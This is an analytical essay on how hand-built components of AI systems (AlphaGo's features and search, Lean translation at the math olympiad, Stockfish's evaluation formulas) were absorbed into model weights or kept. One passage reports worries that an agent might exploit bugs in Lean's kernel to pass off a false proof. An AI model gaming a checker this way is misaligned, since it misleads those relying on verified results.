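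But much of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from better engineering. The researchers compared four kinds of network trained on identical games. Using a residual network, a design from image recognition in which information can skip past layers, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. This partly supports Brooks's objection to Sutton, because people had stopped describing ladders to the program but were still working out what kind of network could learn them.

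Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than other elements of the game. AlphaGo's designers had supplied a short calculation that worked out ladders at once. AlphaGo Zero could learn them from experience, but this took a lot of training, and for a while it was worse at ladders than AlphaGo had been. A hand-written component can be hardest to replace when its job requires a long, exact sequence of steps, even if that job is easy to program.

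AlphaGo Zero also kept some knowledge of Go. The search used the game's exact rules to generate positions and score finished games. The network's layers matched the grid of the board. Because a rotated or reflected position has the same value, the program made eight versions of each training position and also rotated positions at random during search. The researchers tuned the search settings automatically.

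### AlphaZero in three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Neither game has Go's symmetries, so the resulting program, AlphaZero, did not use them, even for Go. It also dropped the 400-game test between successive networks and the separate tuning of the search. The researchers still adjusted one setting for each game, using the typical number of legal moves to scale the random noise that makes the program explore.

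AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. In 34 hours of training, it had played 21 million games, more than four times as many as its opponent. AlphaGo Zero had used the board's symmetries to turn each position into eight, and AlphaZero made up for not doing so by playing more games. Across the three games, 5,000 TPUs generated the self-play and 64 newer ones trained the networks. This matters for the absorption lag because a developer without that much hardware might have found the symmetries well worth keeping.

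In chess, AlphaZero did without a much larger body of human work. Stockfish, the leading chess program it faced, judged positions by features such as pawn structure and king safety, and had a prepared book of openings and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero used none of these. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and over 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In shogi, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion program Elmo.

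A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), published in *Science*, reported longer matches. The Next Web (2018) reported 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish, and training times of nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go.

These results show that a program could do without the chess knowledge, though that knowledge may still have been useful. Silver and colleagues thought it likely that some of the conventional techniques would have improved AlphaZero further, but left them out to test a pure method. Developers who mainly want to win have a reason to put such parts back, as those behind the Go program KataGo and several chess engines did.

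### MuZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero still needed exact rules during search to calculate the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves and recognise when an imagined game had ended. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with a learned model for all three purposes inside the search tree.

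MuZero's network has three functions. The first converts what the program observes, such as the last few board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did. The search works as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next without calculating board positions.

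Training feeds a real sequence of moves through the second function for five steps and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. The loss adds up the errors in the reward, the value and the move probabilities, with a penalty on large weights. As in AlphaGo Zero, the search supplies the target for the move probabilities. Nothing requires a hidden state to describe the board, so the learned model keeps only what helps it predict the reward, the value and the move probabilities.

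MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, using a somewhat smaller network for each evaluation. The same method also learned to play 57 Atari games without a simulator to search with. After 12 hours of training on each game, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of them.

DeepMind described MuZero as mastering these games without knowing their rules. This is true of the inside of the search, but people and the game environment still supplied several things:

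- **Legal moves.** MuZero asked the environment which moves were legal in the current position and excluded the rest. Deeper in the tree it had no such list, and the network quickly learned not to predict moves that never occurred.
- **Real outcomes.** In board games the environment announced a win, draw or loss at the end, and MuZero trained on that result. Somebody still had to program the rules in order for the games to take place.
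- **A designed search.** People wrote the formula for choosing which move to explore, a slightly extended version of AlphaGo Zero's, and set its constants. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.
- **A choice of inputs.** In chess, MuZero received the last 100 board positions instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws correctly. Chess players can claim a draw after fifty moves each without progress, and the researchers had to know that such rules existed to see why eight positions were too few.

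The program that chooses moves no longer contained the rules, but the environment in which it practised still applied them. The corresponding change for a language model would be to remove a hand-written description of a company's software from the harness and let the model learn by using the software. This would still require the software itself and some way of reporting whether each attempt had worked.

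### How much of the search the weights took over

The AlphaGo Zero paper contains a direct test of absorption. In the same tournament, the researchers entered the 40-day network without search, so it played the move with the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which used a search running on 176 GPUs, was rated 89 points higher, and Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 147 points lower, at 2,908, in the first paper. About two years after AlphaGo Fan beat him, a network could play at roughly the same level as that program in a single pass.

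With search, however, the same network rated 5,185. The 2,130-point gap means that the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, if the Elo formula holds over so wide a range. The network alone also rated 684 points below AlphaGo Lee. Training had made it about as strong as the entire 2015 program, but adding search still made it much stronger.

Search added more to AlphaGo Zero's rating than to AlphaGo's. AlphaGo's policy network alone rated 1,517, and the distributed program built on it rated about 3,140, a difference of roughly 1,620 points. The corresponding difference for AlphaGo Zero was 2,130. The comparison is rough because the hardware and the searches differed, but it gives no sign that search was becoming unnecessary at the highest level of play. Like the checker in the earlier calculation, search was no longer needed to reach a fixed milestone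 but was still useful at the frontier.

Other measurements gave similar results. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero that lets researchers outside DeepMind repeat such tests, found that doubling the amount of search still added about 200 Elo points to the final model. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) reported that the system gained more than 1,000 Elo points in Go when its time per move rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. This is about nine doublings, with an average gain of more than 110 points each.

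In Atari, by contrast, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more search improved the trained program's scores only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100 simulations. The program still performed well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network alone. They suggested that the network had internalised the benefits of search, which would mean the weights had absorbed it. They also suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari, which would make long searches less useful. In that case, a more accurate model might make search valuable again.

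Even in Atari, search remained important during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks trained with more simulations per move improved faster and reached higher scores, even though the researchers tested them all with the same amount of search. When they replaced search-based training with a standard method that learns values directly from play, the program learned more slowly and ended with much lower scores. A developer would still need search to train the next Atari network, although a user who saw only the finished one might conclude that search had disappeared.

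### What carries over to language models

DeepMind could discard human games because its programs could generate their own training data. A program can try any move in Go without risk and determine the winner from the rules, so only hardware limits the number of games it can play. Some language model tasks are similar. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's later system for olympiad mathematics, applied AlphaZero's method there. Test suites can partly verify code. Nobody has an equivalent for a legal opinion or a business plan, where results may take years and people may disagree about whether they were good. In such fields, the history of Go offers little reason to expect that models will soon manage without human examples. MuZero removes only the need for exact rules during search, and it must still play a great many games and receive a true score.

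The way the systems changed also limits the comparison. The same research group trained each version afresh and chose what to leave out, often to show that it could. Nobody put a stronger general model into AlphaGo's old harness and found that the rollouts no longer helped. Of the five fates, this was the one in which skills are trained in, here by a method designed to replace the human parts. The history is good evidence that deliberate effort can remove a component, but weak evidence about how often components become unnecessary without it. The papers also describe successful removals, and a failed one would have been less likely to be the main result of a Nature article.

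A language model also handles a wider range of tasks than these programs. The AlphaZero algorithm was general, but each game had its own network, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Developers of language models train one network for many tasks. This could speed up absorption, because an ability learned from mathematics may make a component in a coding harness unnecessary. It could also slow absorption, because few developers would run 29 million practice attempts on one customer's workflow.

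The human games and input features were knowledge built into training. The rollout policy and the rules inside the search were closer to harness components because they ran whenever the program played, and both were removed. Tree search stayed, and it is the component most similar to harness methods that sample many answers and select among them. One would expect this division from Sutton's essay, though Marcus could cite the survival of tree search as evidence for the other side.

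The papers allow rough estimates of the absorption lag. The dates below are for the matches and first publications, so some of the true lags were probably shorter.

| Milestone | Component | With the component | Without it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating Lee Sedol, or the program that did | Human games, tactical features and rollouts | March 2016 | October 2017 | 19 months |
| Superhuman chess and shogi through self-play | Exact rules inside the search | December 2017 | November 2019 | 23 months |
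| Fan Hui's level at Go, by rating | Tree search in play | October 2015 | October 2017 | 24 months |
| AlphaGo Lee's level at Go, by rating | Tree search in play | March 2016 | Not reached by AlphaGo Zero's network in October 2017 | More than 19 months |

A forecaster who heavily discounted the victory over Lee Sedol because AlphaGo had studied human games would have had to revise that judgement less than two years later, when AlphaGo Zero played better without them. The discount would have been more reasonable in a forecast of what a network could do in a single pass, because AlphaGo Zero still used search to choose its moves.

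## Olympiad mathematics from formal language to ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. An AI system came within a point of a gold medal in 2024, and several had full marks by 2026. The 2024 system needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and took up to three days to solve them. In 2025, two systems scored higher using the same text and time limits as the students. These systems were not successive versions of one design, as the programs from AlphaGo to MuZero were, so it is less clear that a model took over the work of the old components.

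### The 2024 system

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that one program, AlphaProof, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and another, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem.

AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. People write statements and proofs in Lean so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The claim that the sum of two even integers is even becomes

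`example (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)`

AlphaProof could not work from the contest problems as written, so experts first translated them into Lean. They had to be careful, because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem does not solve the original. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals −1 for integers but 0 for natural numbers, so the translator has to declare the right type.

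AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's training method. The Lean kernel checked each attempted proof, much as the rules of Go had determined the result of each game for AlphaZero. A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof spent weeks searching for proofs or disproofs of such problems and learned from each one the kernel accepted. During the contest, it kept training on variations it generated of the contest problems until it could solve the originals.

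Google already had a program that translated problems into Lean, but people translated the contest problems, presumably because a mistranslation would have lost seven points. Mistranslations matter less in training, where the result is just a different problem to practice on.

AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which proposed extra points and lines for the diagram, with a hand-built engine that worked out their consequences. It solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version. Together, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others they solved. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. They scored 28 points in total, one below the gold medal threshold.

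### Ordinary language in 2025

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's mode for hard reasoning problems, solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model turned the official problem text into finished proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they use for students.

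Deep Think still had some help. It used "parallel thinking", which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Google had also trained this version further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, given it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

The collection and the hints were probably unnecessary. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a Deep Think system without IMO problems or IMO-specific instructions could reach the same score. His statement is the closest thing to a removal test in the 2025 results, although it does not cover parallel thinking or the extra training.

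OpenAI announced the same score two days before Google. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI did not enter the competition but tested an experimental model on the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other tools. Three former gold medallists marked the proofs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described the model as a general reasoning system and used no IMO-specific context. Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* notes that the model used a lot of computation while answering. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not review the system behind them, so information about how much help each model received comes from the companies.

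### What became of the 2024 components

| Component in 2024 | What did its work in 2025 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' translation of problems into Lean, and of proofs back | The model read and wrote ordinary language | Outgrown |
| Lean's check on every proof | The model's own reasoning | Outgrown for the olympiad, kept for research |
| Search over proof steps | Long reasoning and parallel thinking | Partly trained in, partly moved to the provider |
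| Training on variations during the contest | Nothing comparable | Outgrown |
| A separate geometry program with a hand-built engine | The same model that solved the other problems | Outgrown |

Translation is the clearest case because it made up for AlphaProof's inability to work outside Lean, a weakness that general language models never had. Proof search is harder to classify because Google trained Gemini specifically on theorem proving. That training presumably gave Gemini some of the ability that AlphaProof got from searching thousands of proof steps, though Gemini was not trained inside AlphaProof's harness.

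Parallel thinking is better described as "moved to the provider" than as "absorbed". The system still runs several lines of reasoning and combines them, but this happens inside Google's service and the user sees one answer. Outside researchers had been running a cruder version themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a best-of-four test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same contest, in which the model fully solved one problem.

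Luong and Lockhart do not report how the same weights performed without parallel thinking. The closest published comparison is with the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 31.5%, or about 13 points, against Deep Think's 35. The gold-medal version also had extra training and more time to think, so the gap of about 22 points is the combined effect of all these changes. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, reports that the best models it tried on the same contest scored slightly below 40%.

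### Whether Deep Think inherited anything from AlphaProof

If AlphaProof's skills passed into Gemini, they probably did so through distillation, with Gemini learning from proofs that AlphaProof had found. This is possible, since Luong and Lockhart mention theorem-proving data without stating its origin. But the 2024 announcement suggests a more direct predecessor, a natural-language system built on Gemini that Google also tried on that year's problems. This system did not need the problems translated into formal language, and Google reported "great promise" but gave no score.

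The credits for 2024 and 2025 also suggest that Deep Think succeeded the natural-language experiment. All eight people whom Google named as leaders or key contributors for AlphaGeometry 2 were among the leaders and key contributors in 2025. So were two of the three leaders of the 2024 natural-language system. Of the 19 leaders and key contributors named for AlphaProof, only four reappeared, and none of its three leaders did. Thang Luong, who led both the geometry and the natural-language work in 2024, led the whole effort in 2025. Credits cannot show what a model learned, however.

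OpenAI's result is better evidence than Gemini's. OpenAI's general model reached the same score in the same week, although OpenAI had no AlphaProof to learn from and Google did not publish AlphaProof's full method until November 2025. A model could evidently win gold without whatever Gemini may have inherited from AlphaProof.

General reasoning models were also improving quickly enough to explain the result. Epoch AI's analyst looked at the US national olympiad in March 2025, when every model did badly at first, and judged that available models already had much of what they needed to solve many of its problems. In this view, Deep Think's results later that year fulfilled a potential that was already visible.

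A general model therefore overtook a specialised system. Within a year of the 2024 result, Google's AI no longer needed the translators. Someone could have predicted that change and still wrongly expected it to come from improvements to AlphaProof.

### Harnesses at the 2026 olympiad

Gold was easier to win in 2026, when the cutoff was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* adds that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

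Scores are now too high for the contest to show whether a harness helps the strongest models, though it can still show what a harness does for weaker ones. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models in their providers' own coding agents and in AutoFyn, a harness that was identical for every model. The problems came out after all five models had finished training. A frontier model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

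AutoFyn raised the score of GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, from 20.7 points to 32.0, moving it from the bronze range to gold without changing its weights. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest in both harnesses, so its score could not improve. AutoFyn did not enable the weaker models to solve Problem 3, which they failed to solve in all 18 of their runs across the two harnesses.

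A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models needed a large harness to reach a gold-medal score. The harness kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, used panels of model-based verifiers to score them, and submitted a proof only after a final panel approved it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives the system's official result as 30 points, one above the gold cutoff.

| Contest | System | Help around the model | Points | Gold cutoff |
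|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Human translation, Lean, days of search | 28 | 29 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Parallel thinking, sample solutions, hints | 35 | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Extended computation, no tools | 35 | 35 |
| 2026 | Nemotron | Pool of proofs, panels of verifiers | 30 | 29 |
| 2026 | GLM 5.2 | Provider's coding agent | 20.7 | 29 |
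| 2026 | GLM 5.2 | AutoFyn | 32.0 | 29 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Either of these two kinds of harness | 42 | 29 |

Nemotron's verifiers also overestimated the system's score at the end of the contest. They put it at about 32, two points too high, because they gave too much credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned only one point each from the official markers. A model that judges proofs in ordinary language can accept a plausible argument with a gap in it. Lean's kernel would reject such a proof, which is why some developers still use Lean on problems that the best models can solve without it.

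*Magenta* (2026) describes one such system, which its developers also ran on the 2026 problems. It reasons in ordinary language, writes its own Lean statement and proof, and has Lean check them. A model acting as the final judge then compares the Lean version with the original problem and the informal solution. If the formal proof omits part of the argument or proves a different statement, the judge marks the solution incomplete. So in systems that still use Lean, the model can now do the translators' job. Lean's kernel still checks the proof, and the developers have added the judge to catch translation errors.

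### Lean in the research results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems moved from contest problems to open questions in mathematics. OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and solved a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. For these results, an explanation in words usually came first and a Lean proof afterwards, whereas AlphaProof had found its proofs in Lean first.

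In Anthropic's work on the zeta function, which is central to the theory of prime numbers, Claude found a new result in response to an open-ended request and offered to write it up as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work. At the same time, according to Anthropic, Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

OpenAI's releases that October provide larger-scale evidence. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof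 is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. A system that searched in Lean would have had code for every proof, so most of these results probably did not depend on one.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The Lean version came after the discovery and was used to confirm it, whereas in 2024 people had to write the Lean statement before the search could begin.

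A model given a single prompt may still have relied on a harness, because the developer's service could have run many lines of reasoning to answer it, as Deep Think does. The October results show that people no longer had to break such problems into steps by hand, but they are weaker evidence about what the weights could do in a single line of reasoning.

One weakness of checking a finished proof in Lean is that the model's written proof may differ from the one Lean checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the September Navier-Stokes result. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof that OpenAI had published with it. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but a reader cannot assume that the written argument is also correct.

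Large Lean projects also brought new harness components. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents worked largely on its own for eleven days. People wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

The agents worked in a harness based on a platform called Prove2Me. It kept a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. Anthropic found the graph particularly helpful because it let many agents work at once and made up for their deteriorating memory over a long project. The harness also stored statements and proofs in separate files to save computation, and gave each statement a description in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse earlier results. None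 of these parts would help much with a single olympiad problem, but they became useful when people gave the models much bigger tasks, as the checker did on longer tasks in the earlier calculation.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) contrasts this proof with two other results that Alpöge and colleagues announced that day, both of which came with papers people can read.

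The proof took much more human guidance than OpenAI's October results. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model, unlike other recent AI results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. By that account, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for trying this on the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead and supplied dozens of steps that astonished him. The timeline in the announcement runs from October 6, when OpenAI published a related advance, to November 16.

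The experts who helped AlphaProof in 2024 translated the problems, which took skill but no idea of how to solve them, whereas Alpöge contributed part of the solution. A forecaster who discounts the 2024 result because people prepared the problems should be at least as cautious about crediting the Riemann proof to Claude alone. The comparison with October suggests that guidance like Alpöge's matters most for problems at the limit of what models can do.

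It is less clear how much software surrounded Claude. The proof fills 175,187 files, far more than any context window can hold, so something outside the model must have stored the finished parts and tracked how they fitted together. The Fermat project had used a harness for this at the same company three months earlier, but that does not establish that Alpöge used the same one.

Lean had a larger part in this proof than in OpenAI's October results. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he dismissed it as unreadable. The guiding ideas came from ordinary mathematical reasoning, but the complete argument existed only in Lean. Lean was necessary because the proof was so long. If a model wrote each of the 175,187 files correctly 99.999% of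 the time, and errors were independent, there would be only about a 17% chance that all of them were correct. Checking each file lets the model correct an error before building on it.

Lean's main use has therefore shifted from finding proofs to checking them, although the two jobs overlap in very long proofs. Checking has also become more demanding as models have improved. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel that year. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being asked. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a proof checker formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

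Con-leche was one of several checkers that accepted the Riemann proof within about a day of its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of every file, which found no errors.

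Rubinstein has also been working with Claude, Codex and Gemini on an explanation for human readers. The draft of November 22 was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. In 2024, experts translated proofs out of Lean, a job that Deep Think made unnecessary a year later. That job has now returned on a much larger scale, with models helping.

People have also had less and less to write when stating problems formally. In 2024, experts translated each contest problem into Lean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they wrote a single line. For the Riemann hypothesis, they didn't need to write a new statement because Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, already contained one that specialists had examined carefully. Models can write such statements too, but anyone who relies on a 17-million-line proof without reading it needs to be sure that its one-line statement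 means what they think it means.

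## Other lineages, including cases where hand-built parts stayed or returned

The Go programs and the olympiad systems are famous partly because hand-built parts disappeared from them, while failed attempts to remove a part usually go unpublished. Famous cases therefore cannot show how often parts disappear. Suppose developers use 100 hand-built parts and 30 eventually disappear. If half of the disappearances become well known but only a tenth of the survivals do, people will hear of 15 disappearances and 7 survivals. Parts will seem to disappear 68% of the time instead of 30%.

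Looking at more lineages helps, but the available ones are not a random sample either. The Go program KataGo and the chess program Stockfish are interesting because their developers kept or restored hand-built parts that AlphaZero had done without. Protein structure prediction, the board game Diplomacy and self-driving cars each have a well-known early system and later ones to compare with it. Such comparisons exclude any system that people abandoned without a successor.

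### Go features return in KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which learns by AlphaZero's method. However, Wu restored some of the hand-built inputs that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. KataGo's network receives grids that show which groups of stones are close to capture, which areas are permanently safe, and which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, so KataGo, like AlphaGo, does not have to learn ladders from experience.

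Wu also gave the network more to predict. AlphaZero's network learns only who won from the result of a game, while KataGo's also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows which corner, whereas the loss alone doesn't show where the mistake was.

KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, the open version of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation. To find out which techniques accounted for the reduction, Wu ran shorter trainings of about two days, each with one technique removed.

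| Technique removed | Specific to Go? | Elo lost | Extra training time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | Yes | 190 | 1.65× |
| Combining information from the whole board | No | 176 | 1.60× |
| Go features and two small shortcuts | Yes | 161 | 1.55× |
| Varying the amount of search between moves | No | 87 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 74 | 1.30× |
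| Forced exploration, filtered out of the training data | No | 53 | 1.25× |

The six factors multiply to about 9. The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones for 2.6. Wu suspects the true total is higher, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Wu also attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. If the Go-specific techniques gave the same speedup throughout the full run, KataGo would have needed about seven weeks without them instead of 19 days.

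Most of the measured saving therefore came from general methods, as Sutton would expect, but the knowledge of Go also helped. The two-day runs measure how fast the program learns, and a developer with enough hardware could presumably reach the same strength without the Go-specific features. Wu writes that AlphaZero succeeded without them but is "far from obsoleting them". The features may also have made KataGo more robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which calls KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program of its time, credits Wu's changes as a group with protecting it from some known weaknesses of earlier programs.

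### What Stockfish replaced and what it kept

Until 2020 the chess engine Stockfish evaluated positions with formulas that chess experts had written and tuned. That August its developers added a small neural network to do the same job. In test matches, the engine was about 90 Elo points stronger with the network than with the formulas, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Both methods were used with the same alpha-beta search, a form of look-ahead that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

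The formulas also helped produce the network's first training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the network learned from the judgements of an earlier Stockfish, which used human chess heuristics. This is a clear case of "trained in", by distillation from the old component combined with some search.

The developers kept the formulas for five more releases, partly in the hope that they would suggest new inputs for the network. When they removed the formulas in July 2023, they wrote that this "did not materialize" (Next Chess Move, *Remove classical evaluation*). The formulas made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and deleting them lowered its rating by roughly 2 Elo points. By then the program used them only in positions that were almost decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Stockfish 16.1, released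 in 2024, used a second, smaller network for those positions, and version 19 removed that network in September 2026. The formulas had lost most of their value about three years before the developers deleted them, so measuring the absorption lag by the deletion date can make it look longer than it was.

Hand-specified chess knowledge then returned in another form in November 2025, when Stockfish's developers, after more than half a year of work, added network inputs showing which pieces attack which others. One test on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) measured a gain of about 14 Elo points on ARM processors. AlphaZero's much larger network had to compute such threats itself. Stockfish's network is small because the search runs it so often that each evaluation must be very fast. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second.

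Three months later the developers removed the new inputs for attacks on a king, and the program passed tests designed to detect a loss of strength (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). Stockfish 19 dropped more threat inputs as redundant but added new inputs describing pairs of pawns. It gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, partly because of other changes.

In Stockfish's old formulas, people decided how much a threat was worth. People have now gone back to choosing inputs for the network, but these only mark that a threat exists, and training determines its value. The training data also depends less on human judgement. The hundreds of billions of positions that Stockfish's network learns from are now scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open program that learned by AlphaZero's method.

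Stockfish has used search throughout. Version 18 introduced what its developers call a "heavily refined" search, which corrects its evaluations using patterns it finds while searching. Humans engineered much of this refinement, so Stockfish's search is harder to describe as a purely general method than AlphaZero's.

### A chess player without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to train the search into a network. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which produced about 15 billion evaluations. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To play, the network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

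They then ran a tournament between this network and several other players.

| Player | Search while playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | No | 1,777 |
| The new network | No | 2,299 |
| Leela's value network | No | 2,418 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,470 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,858 |

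The student was 412 rating points weaker than its teacher, which means scoring about 9% of the points in a match. Larger versions of the network did better, but Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether size alone would close the gap. They also note that the method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a student much stronger than that teacher. This kind of distillation can remove search from the finished player, but only after someone has built a system that uses search.

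The network reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level, against people in fast online games, but only 2,299 against other programs. This may be because people resign lost positions while programs play on, which exposed a weakness in the network. When it was winning easily, it rated several moves at nearly 100% and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. Although the network was designed to play without search, Ruoss and colleagues had to add a small harness. If the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. Another rule checked for draws by repetition, which the network could not detect because its input left out the earlier positions.

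Leela's networks are stronger without search because their developers optimise for playing strength, but their training also uses search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of them, BT4, which learned from games played with tree search and plays at grandmaster level using only its policy network.

The lag was far longer in chess than in Go. A program with search beat the world chess champion in 1997, 27 years before Ruoss and colleagues published their grandmaster-level network in 2024. The two achievements are not equivalent, since fast games against online opponents are easier than a match against a world champion, and one of Leela's networks may have reached grandmaster level sooner. Even so, a Go network took only roughly two years to match Fan Hui's level without search partly because the count starts in 2015, when suitable networks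 and hardware already existed.

### Protein structure

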